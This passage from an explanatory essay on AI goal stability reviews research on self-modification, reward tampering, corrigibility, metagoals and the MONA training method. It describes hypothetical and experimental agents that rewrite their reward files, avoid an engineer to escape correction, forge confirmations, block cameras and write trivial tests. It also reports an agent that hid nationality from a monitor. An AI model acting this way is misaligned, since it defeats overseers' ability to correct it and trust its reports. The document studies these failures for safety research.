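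Like any planning from scratch, this is slow, especially if the agent has to make a full prediction before following each line of thought. Herd and colleagues suggest a compromise in which stored values guide the agent's thoughts, but the agent makes a full prediction before carrying out an action. The planner would keep some shared representation, and the final decision on each action would still depend on the fixed goal.

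### A fixed goal written in learned concepts

A locked store doesn't stop representation drift, the problem Byrnes raised about a fixed cost function computed from a changing world model. Suppose engineers give a robot a permanent rule, 10 points for each delivery to a patient, and the robot has learned from experience which people are patients. It can take either medicines to four people in bed, for 40 points, or coffee to six visitors, for 0. Later it notices that many visitors also have appointments, and its concept of a patient expands to include visitors. The coffee round is now worth 60 points and the medicine round still 40, so the robot delivers the coffee, even though nobody has changed the rule.

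Even a goal with a precise physical description can have this problem. Herd and colleagues cite an agent built to maximise diamonds. A diamond is a simple arrangement of carbon atoms, but the agent might misapply that description once it learns about quarks. The risk is greater for a goal like human happiness, which has no physical description.

People seem to cope with this fairly well. A Christian who first helped the poor because she believed God asked her to often keeps helping them after she loses her faith. Herd and colleagues think she has come to value helping for its own sake. If so, motivation drift protects her from representation drift, because she keeps the subgoal after losing the belief behind it.

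Loosemore's proposal to spread motivation through the whole system relies on a similar effect. If a robot's concern for patients rests equally on 20 concepts and one of them changes its meaning, the other 19 still guide the robot as before. This protects it from a sudden change in one concept, but wouldn't help much if all 20 drifted together, for example because the robot moved to a hospital in another country.

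Herd and colleagues therefore conclude that hard-wired goals prevent motivation drift and make hacking less likely but risk severe representation drift, while brain-like goals have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. An engineer could tell the agent to check its interpretation with people, but the agent would also have to interpret an instruction like "check with me before you do anything I might not like". Herd and colleagues offer arguments but no experiments, and they say that a proper comparison needs more specific designs.

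### Judging a change of goal by the present goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies motivation hacking mathematically. At each step, the paper's agent chooses an ordinary action and any scoring rule to use from the next step on. A real agent would have less freedom to change its goal, so if this one keeps its goal, real ones should too.

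One example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves and gets a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it type a command replacing its scoring rule with one that always returns 1. It could then get a perfect score without winning a game.

Suppose the hospital robot finds a similar bug with ten steps of its round left. Honest delivery scores 0.6 a step. The robot could instead adopt a goal that scores 1 at every step whatever happens, after which it would have no reason to deliver anything. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent, and each would value the choice differently:

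| Kind of agent | Goal used to score the future | Behaviour it predicts after the change | Keep the goal | Change the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | Any | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Same as before | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | Guided by the new goal | 6 | 0 |

The hedonistic robot changes its goal because ten steps at 1 point each total 10 points, while ten at 0.6 total 6. (A robot that runs forever with a discount factor of 0.9 gets the same totals, since 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 and 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6.) After the change, the robot may care only about staying switched on and stopping anyone from restoring the old goal, so Everitt and colleagues consider this the most dangerous failure.

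The ignorant robot uses the right goal but expects to keep delivering after the change. It therefore sees no difference between the options and might make the change by accident.

The realistic robot predicts that it would stop delivering after the change. That outcome is worth 0 under its present goal, so it refuses the change. If it expected to still make half its deliveries, the change would be worth 3, which is less than the 6 it would get from making them all.

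Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy for its goal, any policy it later switches to will also choose the best actions for that goal. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code, so engineers don't have to penalise all self-modification. Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), had already shown that an agent judging by its present goal would not change that goal, provided it modified itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues' proof also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

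The proof doesn't depend on where the agent stores its goal. A robot could keep its goal in a separate file and still be hedonistic, if its planner scores each future step with whatever the file will contain by then. An agent that mixes goals and knowledge in one network could be realistic if it judged every change by its present values. A separate store probably makes a realistic agent easier to build, because an engineer can copy the present goal and set the planner to score every future step with that copy.

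LeCun's planner scores a proposed sequence of actions with its present costs, so it isn't hedonistic. But it assumes that it will carry out the whole sequence, when it actually makes a new plan after every few actions. If one of those actions changed the weights on its costs, later plans would use the new weights. Unless its world model could predict this, the agent would be ignorant in Everitt and colleagues' sense.

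### What the proof leaves out

The proof concerns an ideal agent that always finds the best policy and knows exactly what each change to itself would do. A real agent might change its goal by mistake while trying to make its code faster. The proof also assumes that the agent's beliefs don't depend on how it has modified itself. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that preserving a goal isn't always good, since an agent with a badly chosen goal would resist people's attempts to correct it.

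Herd and colleagues find the logic valid in the abstract but not entirely convincing. They imagine a safe implant that produces permanent ecstasy. A person who judges it by her present goals refuses, because it would make her stop pursuing them, while a person who adds up her future rewards accepts. Real people may do something in between, because they have enjoyed new pleasures before. The idea of another may already attract them, so even their present motives can give them a reason to accept the implant. A robot with learned values could have the same weakness.

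The proof also doesn't cover representation hacking. In a footnote, Everitt and colleagues note that their chess agent might keep its goal but alter the program that displays the board. Similarly, suppose the hospital robot gets its score from the scanner that confirms each delivery. If it can forge a confirmation at every step, forging is worth 10 and honest delivery is worth 6, even by its present goal. The robot would then deliver nothing to the wards, though its goal would never change. To prevent this, the engineers would have to define the goal so that only a real parcel on a real ward could satisfy it. Herd and colleagues also require this of any hard-wired goal.

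### Goertzel's case against unchangeable parts

Some researchers would rather build goal stability into the whole agent than lock it in one part. Goertzel's paper on metagoals gives several reasons why he doesn't expect locked parts to work in systems at or above the human level. One is that the parts that can learn will find ways around the locked ones. For example, the robot might have an unchangeable rule against entering the operating area and a learned habit of saving time. It could discover that porters will push its trolley through the area if it displays a polite message, which saves time without breaking the rule.

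An advanced agent might also persuade, bribe or bargain with people or other machines to change the locked part. Goertzel thinks human goals are too vague and changeable for anyone to copy them coherently into a machine. He argues that setting one AI system to watch another doesn't solve the problem, because the watcher needs suitable motives too.

Goertzel calls this a strong feeling and refers to his earlier writings for the details. The argument about workarounds is convincing when an agent has a locked rule and other goals that conflict with it. It is weaker against a locked final goal that guides all planning, because a realistic agent has no other motive to get around it. But even that agent could follow a distorted version of its goal if its concepts drifted.

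His alternative is to give the agent **metagoals**, which are goals about how its other goals may change, and to integrate them into its motives, its reasoning and its model of itself. In the simplest version, each change in the goals has to be smaller than the one before:

d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t − N))

Here G(t) is the agent's set of goals at time t, N is the time between comparisons, d measures how different two sets of goals are, and c is a number below 1. Suppose c is 0.8 and the robot's first change is 0.1. The second change must then be smaller than 0.08, the third smaller than 0.064, and so on. All the changes together add up to less than 0.1 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5, so the robot's goals settle down, but they may end up almost five times as far from the original goals as the first change took them.

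Goertzel also considers versions in which the agent can revise the metagoal, or even the way it measures differences between goals. An agent that can revise this measure could make a large change in its goals look small, so he requires each revision of the measure to be small according to the previous measure.

He lists seven things that could go wrong:

- the agent puts too little effort into the metagoal;
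- random events push its goals around faster than the metagoal can steady them;
- a rare but extreme event causes a large change;
- the measure misses important differences;
- the agent's behaviour jumps suddenly instead of changing smoothly;
- the agent switches between several stable sets of goals;
- its self-modifications gradually work around the metagoal.

The last of these is much the same weakness Goertzel sees in unchangeable parts. A metagoal may be harder to evade if it is integrated throughout the agent, but he doesn't prove this, and he describes his mathematics as only semi-formal. He hopes to influence how an agent develops and doesn't claim to guarantee it.

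### What the contraction condition guarantees

Goertzel's metagoals draw on a theorem about contractions, which are rules that bring any two starting points closer together each time someone applies them. MetaMo uses the same idea for the update F, which takes an agent from one motivational state to the next. Mikeda and Goertzel state the requirement as

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y) + ε, with c below 1

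Here x and y are any two motivational states, d is the distance between them, and ε is an allowance for small differences that don't shrink.

The condition is meant to stop small disturbances from growing, which is different from keeping a goal. Suppose the only thing that changes is how much weight the robot gives to making deliveries, and each update multiplies this weight by 0.8:

F(x) = 0.8x

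If two copies of the robot start with weights of 1 and 0.5, the gap between them shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4 after one update and to about 0.05 after ten. The rule meets the condition with c = 0.8 and ε = 0. But the first robot's weight has fallen from 1 to 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, and it will keep falling towards 0, so the weight stabilises as the robot loses its goal of making deliveries.

To preserve the original goal g, the update F also has to leave it unchanged, so g must be a **fixed point**, with F(g) = g. The rule F(x) = 0.8x + 0.2, for example, has a fixed point at 1. A robot that starts with a goal weight of 1 keeps it, and if a disturbance lowers the weight to 0.5, ten updates raise it back to about 0.95. The update depends on what happens around the agent, so the goal has to be a fixed point in every situation the agent meets.

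Exact preservation may be too much to ask, but an approximate version gives a useful limit. If a single update moves the original goal by no more than δ, the agent's goal can never end up further from the original than

(δ + ε) / (1 − c)

With c = 0.8, ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.05. For the rule F(x) = 0.8x, the first update moves the weight from 1 to 0.8, so δ is 0.2 and the limit is 1, which is large enough for the robot to lose the goal completely.

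If the governor in Mikeda and Goertzel's conversational agent covers 20 per cent of the distance to a target at each turn, it changes a goal weight x to 0.8x + 0.2 × target. With a target of 1, the agent keeps its goal, while a target of 0 gives the rule that made the robot lose interest in deliveries. Both versions satisfy the contraction condition equally well, so whether the agent keeps its goal depends on how it chooses the target.

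A strict contraction can even conflict with goal stability. Suppose one robot is built to deliver parcels and another to collect laundry, and neither ever changes its goal. Both goals are stable, but the distance between them never shrinks, so an update that leaves every goal unchanged isn't a contraction. A strict contraction with ε = 0 would eventually give both robots the same goal, whatever goals their engineers chose.

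### Letting goals change slowly

Goertzel doesn't think an advanced agent should always keep its goals exactly as they are. He expects the step-by-step contraction to become too restrictive as agents grow more intelligent, and proposes **moderated goal evolution** as an alternative. In one version, the agent's goals may change by at most k in each period:

d(G(t + N), G(t)) ≤ k

This limits the speed of change but not the total. If k is 0.01 a day, the robot's goals could be a full unit from the originals after 100 days, as large a change as the delivery weight's fall from 1 to 0. But people would have some time to notice, provided they could read the goals and used a measure that captured the differences they cared about.

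The agent would search for acceptable changes to itself, perhaps by running detailed simulations of the modified versions. Goertzel argues that it would settle into a steady pattern if its possible states stayed within a limited range, a mixture of two workable versions also worked, and small changes had small effects. He thinks this method suits minds with far more computing power than people have or the first general AI systems would have.

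The agent's way of managing change would stay steady, but Goertzel says of an earlier version that the agent's basic goals could still "evolve radically and unpredictably". He therefore also suggests a hybrid, in which the agent lets its goals change gradually when it understands its situation well and keeps them fixed when it is too uncertain.

In his 2026 post on goals that grow back, Goertzel describes agents that ran on a laptop in a dorm room and revised the details of their own goals. He remarks that running them was quite different from theorising, but this work falls far short of testing whether metagoals keep an agent's final goals within a chosen limit.

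### Does a general agent need a fixed outermost goal?

Much of the debate about goal stability assumes that an advanced agent will have one final goal that never changes. The blogger nostalgebraist questioned this in *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022). In the usual picture, a fixed goal lies outside all the agent's skills and determines when the agent uses them. The agent may be excellent at chess or at predicting people, but nothing it learns from these activities can change the goal. Such agents are called wrapper-minds, as in nostalgebraist's *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022).

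People don't seem to be built to keep fixed goals. Their goals change over time, often with their approval, yet they are the most capable general planners known. Nostalgebraist accepted that an agent with a fixed goal would protect it, as the realistic robot does, but asked why such an agent would arise. This matters because an agent without a fixed goal might be uncertain about morality and open to persuasion, like a person.

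Rob Bensinger, a reader who answered *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, thought that an agent's goals may start out unstable and become more stable. An agent whose goals keep changing is like a group of agents fighting over the same resources. Bensinger imagined a woman, Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice has a reason to chain up the werewolf or find a cure. The two might also agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal, because otherwise each would waste effort undoing the other's work.

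Nostalgebraist doubted that stable optimisers are more effective. Engineers who train neural networks use powerful optimisation every day, but they never use it to run the whole project. When they see that the result exploits a flaw in the measure of success, they change the measure or the data. Managers likewise tend to prefer staff who check in often to staff who write down a formula for the project's goals and pursue it relentlessly. Nostalgebraist added that a capable agent with changing goals would see the danger of turning itself into a relentless optimiser, just as people do.

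Another reader replied that the agent might go ahead if it had enough time and good enough guarantees that the result would share its values. This is reasonable, but it makes the tendency towards a fixed goal depend on the agent first solving a very hard problem.

Quintin Pope proposed a different account of how goals develop. He expects learning systems to have many values that depend on the situation and change as the systems meet new situations. When their old values give poor guidance, they look for new ones that fit. For example, a person with ordinary values, such as not stealing and being kind, may not know which charity to support. She might consider utilitarianism, the view that she should do whatever produces the most wellbeing. If utilitarianism then implies that something terrible is right in a familiar situation, she can modify it, limit it to choices about charity or reject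 it. Pope thinks this process is what people call moral philosophy, and that machines with learned values would probably do something similar.

According to Pope, an agent can change its goals without abandoning its old ones, because its old values help choose the new ones. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent also judges a change by its present goals, but Pope's agent may have good reasons to accept one. Pope also expects sufficiently rational values to reach a joint compromise, after which the agent would act as though it had one overall goal. He therefore partly agrees with Bensinger about the outcome, but he expects the goal to be much less alien.

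A reader called TekhneMakre argued that many worries about advanced AI don't require a fixed goal. An agent that keeps changing its mind can still use money, information and computing power. And if it has a large effect on the world, its behaviour must be somewhat consistent, or its actions would have cancelled out. This is a good reason not to treat changing goals as safe, but it doesn't show that the goals would be fixed, since people also gather resources and have large effects even though their goals change.

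Another reader, who later reviewed the discussion, thought the pull towards a fixed outermost goal would be tiny, if it existed at all, compared with the pull towards goals that people deliberately train into a system. The main reason given was that what a neural network learns depends enormously on its training data, so people should be very sceptical of claims about what all advanced agents will want regardless of their training.

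Jacob Pfau suggested that both sides could be right about different systems. Training might first produce an agent with several separate goals, each useful in its own situations, and that arrangement might persist because it works. A much more capable agent might still end up with a single goal. People and today's language-model agents are good evidence for the first claim, since they can do a great deal without a single fixed goal. There is no comparable evidence for the second, because nobody has yet observed which motives an agent keeps when it is capable enough to redesign them.

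## Which arrangement makes an agent easier to correct?

Suppose a hospital's staff find that their robot has been delivering post before insulin. To correct it, they need to be able to read its goals, change them, and have the change affect what the robot does. A separate goal component helps most with the first two, while the third depends more on the planner.

### Reading, changing and taking effect

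If the robot's goals are in a list, the staff can open it and see that someone has entered 10 points for delivering post and 1 for delivering insulin. In a value function, they will find thousands of numbers that mix those points with facts about batteries and lifts. But a list shows only the goals that someone wrote down. If the planner also pursues a goal that isn't on the list, such as selling charging time, the list can be accurate and the staff still won't learn from it why the robot stops so often.

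A list is also easy to change. An engineer can swap the 10 and the 1 without changing the robot's knowledge of the building, whereas retraining a network that mixes goals with that knowledge might also damage the robot's ability to navigate. But the engineer can't edit an aim that isn't on the list, and if the planner has write access to the list, it can undo the engineer's changes.

The new goal takes effect only if it reaches whatever chooses the robot's actions. A planner that works out each route from the current list will respond at once, but one that relies on trained habits or its own past behaviour may carry on as before, as some language models did when researchers replaced the goal in their prompts. If the planner has an aim of its own, it may follow the new list and still serve that aim, for example by taking the insulin first but going past its owner's chargers. People also don't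 yet know how reliably they could retarget a search that a network has learned.

To confirm a correction, the staff therefore have to test the robot in situations where the old goal, the new goal and any suspected hidden aim would lead to different actions, rather than just check that the file has changed.

### A goal file is still part of the world

A separate file protects the robot's goals only if the planner can't affect the file. But the robot may be able to reach the computer that stores it, and the engineers who edit it may believe what the robot tells them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that can influence the process that rewards them.

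The intended reward function would reward the task people want done, while the implemented reward function is the program that produces the scores. At time t the agent receives R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ is the settings of the implemented reward function at that moment. People want the agent to maximise R(Sₜ; Θ*), where Θ* is the settings they intended. **Reward tampering** means that the agent inappropriately influences the reward process, which can break the link between the implemented and intended rewards.

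Tampering can be direct. In some versions of Super Mario, a certain sequence of moves lets a player run any program from inside the game, so a capable agent could set its own score. In the 1950s, experimenters put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains, and the rats pressed a button to stimulate themselves until they forgot to eat and sleep.

In Everitt and colleagues' main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a small grid. One square holds the reward setting for rocks and another the setting for diamonds. Each setting is 1 or −1 and switches when the agent steps on its square. A user on a third square corrects both settings if the agent visits. The user wants diamonds, but the settings start out wrong and reward rocks.

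In a grid with two rocks and one diamond, an agent with the wrong settings can earn 2 at each step by leaving only the rocks in the goal area. After a correction, it can earn 1 for the diamond. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent switches both settings to 1, because it can then push all three objects into the goal area and earn 3.

The settings in this example are completely separate from the planner, but the agent can still reach them. Engineers could isolate or encrypt the reward process, which may be enough for today's delivery robots. Everitt and colleagues don't expect such defences to keep working as agents become more capable, so they look for designs that give the agent no reason to tamper.

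### Judging plans by the current reward function

One remedy is **current-reward optimisation**, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code. At time k, an ordinary agent chooses actions to maximise the sum of its future rewards,

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

while an agent with the remedy maximises

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

The second agent scores every future state with its current settings. Changing next week's settings can't raise the score that today's settings give next week's states, so the agent no longer gains by giving itself an easier goal.

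The remedy also gives the agent a reason to resist correction. Suppose the hospital robot still has the wrong list, which gives 10 points for delivering post and 1 for delivering insulin, and has time for six deliveries. If it passes the engineer's desk, she will swap the two numbers and it will spend the day delivering insulin. Avoiding the desk takes as long as one delivery, and so does breaking into the file and replacing the list with a rule that gives 100 points per delivery slot, whatever the robot does.

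| How the robot scores its options | Pass the desk | Go round the desk | Rewrite the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whatever the file will contain | 60 | 50 | 500 |
| By the current file, predicting how changes will affect its behaviour | 6 | 50 | 0 |
| By the current file, assuming its behaviour won't change | 60 | 50 | 50 |

The robot in the top row rewrites the file, like the hedonistic agent in the earlier study of self-modification. The robot in the middle row leaves the file alone, like the realistic agent. But it predicts that after a correction it would make six insulin deliveries, which are worth only 6 points by its current list, so it takes the long way round to avoid the engineer.

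This robot protects its file only because the file will control its later actions, which affect how many letters are delivered. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the only reason such an agent can have to influence its reward function is to preserve it. In their grid, the agent avoids the user and collects rocks.

So a current-reward agent that plans this carefully protects whatever goal it has, including a mistaken one. This protection is useful if the engineers got the list right and mainly fear accidents, but dangerous if they expect to revise the list, as they almost certainly will.

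### Making correction harmless to the agent's plans

The robot in the bottom row shows the simplest repair. It plans as though its current goal will guide all its later actions, so it expects to lose nothing from a correction and walks straight past the desk. The idea comes from Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's 2016 work on agents that people can safely interrupt. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, this kind of agent neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

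Because the repair works by leaving something out of the agent's predictions, the agent won't protect its goals from accidental changes either. Everitt and colleagues say the right choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function or to let people change it. The robot is also only indifferent to correction, so it would have no reason to visit the desk if the desk were out of its way.

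Even this indifference depends on assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. Suppose the hospital's lifts read the robot's list and gave priority to robots that ranked insulin highly. The robot might then edit its list to get faster lifts, even if it planned as though its own behaviour would never change.

Another fix is for the agent to treat everything people say about the goal as evidence. It tries to maximise the intended reward, which it can't observe, and uses corrections to learn what that reward is. This gives it a reason to visit the engineer as soon as possible. It wouldn't gain by feeding itself false corrections, because it would learn nothing from them about what she wants.

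However, the robot will respond to correction only as much as its designers' assumptions allow. Suppose it starts out 50 per cent confident that insulin should come first, and the engineer tells it so. Its confidence rises to 90 per cent if the designers assumed that engineers are right 90 per cent of the time, but stays at 50 per cent if they assumed that engineers are right only half the time. The robot can't learn from experience how often engineers are right, because it never sees the intended reward. It might also look for evidence in ways people wouldn't like, such as questioning the engineer all night.

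*The Off-Switch Game* (2017) showed that an agent will accept being switched off if it is trying to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the agent must already be trying to do what the person wants, and getting it to do so is a large part of the original problem.

In a third repair, the agent predicts what reward function people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. For example, the robot might predict what the engineer would have put in the list if it had stayed parked beside her all day. Manipulating her would then gain it nothing, because the parked robot wouldn't have manipulated her. But if she changes the list because she saw the robot block a fire door on its rounds, the robot might ignore this useful correction, since she wouldn't have made it if the robot had stayed parked.

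Everitt and colleagues suggest combining these methods. The agent would learn about the intended goal from people but plan as though the learning process would never change. If the learning went wrong, people could replace it with a plain list, and the agent would have no reason to stop them.

### Ranking correction above the task

Researchers use the word **corrigible** for an agent that cooperates with correction. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced it to the field in 2015, with a list of requirements for an agent that has a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, neither prevent nor cause the press, and make sure any new agents it builds are corrigible too. Otherwise, it should pursue its ordinary goal. Soares and his colleagues showed how hard it is to write one scoring rule that meets all these requirements.

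*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) divides the rule into five separate parts and ranks them strictly, with deference to people, access to the off switch, honesty and low impact all ahead of the task. Under a ranking like this, no number of letters could make up for dodging the engineer, whereas five were enough in the table above.

This is a good use of a separate goal component, because people can read the ranking and see that the task comes last. The agent still has to measure deference and honesty, and in practice it would learn those measures from data. If the robot learned that deference means staying out of engineers' way, its top-ranked goal would make it go round the desk. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* describes learning accurate measures as the main remaining problem.

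*Corrigibility Transformation* proposes another repair, meant to turn any goal into a version that allows updates. The repair uses the agent's own predictions of what would happen under certain conditions, so it also depends on the agent predicting honestly and accurately.

### Deceiving the reward function

An agent can also tamper with the inputs to its reward function rather than the function itself, as the hospital robot would by forging delivery confirmations. In another version of the grid, the agent can do the equivalent of sticking pictures of diamonds on its camera lens.

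One solution is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs instead of its raw observations. An agent that has stuck a picture of a diamond on its lens presumably still believes there is no diamond in front of it, because it needs accurate beliefs to plan well. Its reward would stay low.

This makes the goal component depend more on the world model, so the interface between them is no longer narrow. It also brings back the problem of a fixed reward function reading a changing world model. For example, a world model might store a 90 per cent chance that a parcel has arrived as (0.9, 0.1), and after retraining store the same probability as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function that reads the first number would then reward the opposite outcome.

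An agent that foresees this has a reason to stop people from retraining its world model as well as its goals. It can again avoid the problem by planning as though the model won't change, provided that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The agent then has no reason to interfere, but people still have to update the reward function whenever the meaning of the stored beliefs changes.

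Everitt and colleagues' results concern what an agent has a reason to do, and they left turning the designs into practical algorithms to later work. The analysis also assumes that the agent pursues the reward it is given. A planner that has learned a different aim may have reasons to interfere with correction, whichever reward function its designers install.

### Training on one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) changes how an agent learns to plan instead of where it stores its goals. It addresses **reward hacking**, in which an agent gets a high score in a way its designers wouldn't want. Reward hacking is hardest to notice when it takes several steps that each look harmless.

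Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early action with later rewards. Suppose the hospital robot can park a trolley in front of a corridor camera, which loses it 1 point, and then take a forbidden shortcut unseen for 10 points. Going straight to the ward earns 0 points for the first step and 6 for the second. Blocking the camera and taking the shortcut earns 9 points in total, compared with 6 for going straight to the ward, so training makes the robot more likely to block the camera.

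MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, scores each step by itself:

score = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer judges how useful the step is likely to be in the long run, without waiting to see what happens. She might give 5 points for setting off towards the ward and 0 for parking a trolley in a corridor. Setting off then scores 5 and parking scores −1, so training doesn't strengthen the trick. This works even if she doesn't realise what the trolley is for, as long as she sees no good reason for moving it.

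In this arrangement, training can teach long plans only through the overseer's judgement. The arrangement also removes one reason for the agent to resist correction, because later rewards don't count toward its current step. The agent still has an incentive to win approval for that step, including by misleading the overseer.

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both agents received the same feedback in each setting, and they differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

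In the first setting, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned points for correct tests, but not for covering the problem well. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests. For example, when the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. Its measured reward was lower than the ordinary agent's, but its programs did better on good tests that neither agent had seen.

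The second setting was a simulated loan office. The model summarised each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers made up the data so that cash flow predicted the "right" answer 70 per cent of the time and nationality always did. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

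The MONA agent reached about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, though a monitor that read every summary found almost no references to nationality. When the researchers switched only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's hardly changed.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, was a four-by-four grid. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera would then end the game. But it could block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in for twice the reward. In the version that used a neural network, the ordinary agent ended up cheating 91.5 per cent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. Retraining with MONA also corrected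 an agent that always cheated at first, so the method doesn't work only by keeping agents from discovering the trick.

The overseer's approval has to come from a prediction, because if it depends on what actually happens, the agent can gain by influencing what happens. In another version of the loan test, the researchers replaced the prediction with the result of letting a fixed model finish the job. The agent cheated again, by learning to write summaries whose tone led that model to decide by nationality.

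These are clear results, but the researchers designed all three settings to contain a tempting trick. Two of the settings had only two steps, and the programming agent started from a prompt to be a bad programmer, so that it had something to learn.

### What MONA costs

MONA will generally earn less measured reward than ordinary training because it gives up plans whose value the overseer can't see. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts thought was a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated it poorly, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would struggle to learn such a move.

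How well MONA performs depends on the overseer. MONA provably finds the best possible policy when approval is perfect, and provably does at least as well as an expert when approval reflects how well that expert would do from each point on. In the gridworld experiment, MONA often still worked when the approval contained errors, but with large errors the agent needed to look more steps ahead to do the task, which also made cheating more likely.

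MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. The programming agent could still write a program that recognised the test questions and printed the expected answers. It also doesn't guarantee that an agent won't pursue a long plan for some other reason, such as a goal it acquired earlier in training. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025, for which they thought monitoring would work better. They proposed it for agents whose plans people can no longer follow.

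*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested a trained model as the overseer, which would often be necessary. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, against 99.9 per cent with perfect approval. Heath attributes this to too little training, since his runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that can barely do the task may also be unable to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

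MONA would make the robot's long plans easier for the hospital's staff to understand, because training would have favoured steps that made sense to an overseer. It wouldn't give them a list of goals to read or edit. To change the robot's long-term goals, they would have to change what the overseer approves of and retrain the robot.

### Would a clever agent obey a foolish instruction?

Many of these repairs assume that an agent will follow its goal even when it knows that people meant something else. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that a really intelligent agent wouldn't do this. The title refers to an imagined machine that is told to maximise human happiness and puts everyone on a drip of pleasure-giving drugs.

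He traces such stories to a design that stores knowledge and goals as explicit statements, breaks the goals into subgoals, and picks the actions with the highest expected score. He prefers a design in which a huge number of small elements act as **weak constraints**, each of which can be outweighed by others. The elements influence each other until they settle into a state that satisfies most of the constraints. Goals would work the same way as thoughts, so no single statement would determine what the system does.

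Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the drip gains 10 points for satisfying the constraint "people feel pleasure" but loses 1 point for each of 15 others it violates, including "people agreed to this" and "their doctors would approve". An agent that scores only pleasure would give the plan 10 points, while one that adds up all the constraints would give it −5 and reject it.

Loosemore also thinks the literal-minded machine is incoherent. It would know that its concepts are vague, that its reasoning can contain errors, and that its designers say this plan is one of those errors. The scenario requires the machine to disregard all this. He calls the assumption behind this disregard the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", and predicts that a machine built on it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to use weak constraints.

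The usual reply is that understanding an intention doesn't mean caring about it. A tenant can know what her landlord wants without wanting it herself. The robot with the wrong list may be 99 per cent confident that the engineer meant insulin to come first. It uses that belief to work out that it should avoid her desk. It isn't mistaken about the facts, so learning more facts won't change its goal.

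Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher whom Loosemore criticises, made a similar point in 2011. He argued that people tend to imagine a sensible mind inside the machine that reads its code and corrects the programmers' mistakes, but there is only the code. Programmers could add an instruction to check with them first, but they could get that wrong too. For example, if the machine's goal were to make its programmers satisfied with its code, the best way to achieve it might be to alter their brains. Loosemore objects that this would defeat the purpose of checking. That is true, but the machine would avoid the plan only if it pursued that purpose and not just the wording of its goal.

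The reply defeats Loosemore's claim of a contradiction. An agent can doubt its own reasoning and still keep its goal, because a goal isn't a conclusion that evidence could refute. Loosemore overlooks the same point when he predicts that the machine would redesign itself. If the machine judges a new design by its present goal, it will refuse any change that makes it less likely to achieve that goal.

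But Loosemore's argument is stronger for agents whose goals use learned concepts. If a machine's goal is "make people happy", it has to interpret "happy". It would be odd to build one that understands the word perfectly in conversation but uses a crude version of it when choosing actions. To do so, engineers would have to separate the goal from the rest of the machine's knowledge, as LeCun's frozen cost terms might do. Connecting the two would let the machine correct its goal as its understanding improves. The connection alone isn't enough, because the concept used in the goal also has to end up matching what people meant.

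Loosemore favours minds governed by many weak constraints, and points out that about seven billion of them already exist, in people, while no general intelligence of the other kind does. People show that such a mind can understand instructions sensibly. But some people are confidence tricksters, who understand other people's wishes very well and use that understanding against them. A person's trustworthiness depends on which constraints she has and how strong they are. A design with many constraints is less likely to go badly wrong because of a single error, but someone still has to get most of the constraints right.

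The robot would also be harder to correct by editing. Spreading a goal over many concepts protects it from deliberate changes by engineers as well as from accidental damage, and a goal that re-formed after someone deleted it would be even harder to correct. The staff might have to correct such a robot as they would a colleague, by explaining the mistake, and this would work only if listening to them were among its stronger constraints.

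### Aims outside the written task

Language models have made part of Loosemore's case more plausible than it was in 2014. They learn from a vast amount of human writing and usually interpret ordinary requests sensibly without a precise definition of every word. People can also easily read and change the instructions written for a model, but those instructions don't determine everything an agent pursues.

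In one run of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the ordinary agent for mentioning nationality, which they had meant to penalise. The agent still left nationality out of its summaries and conveyed it indirectly. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training began.

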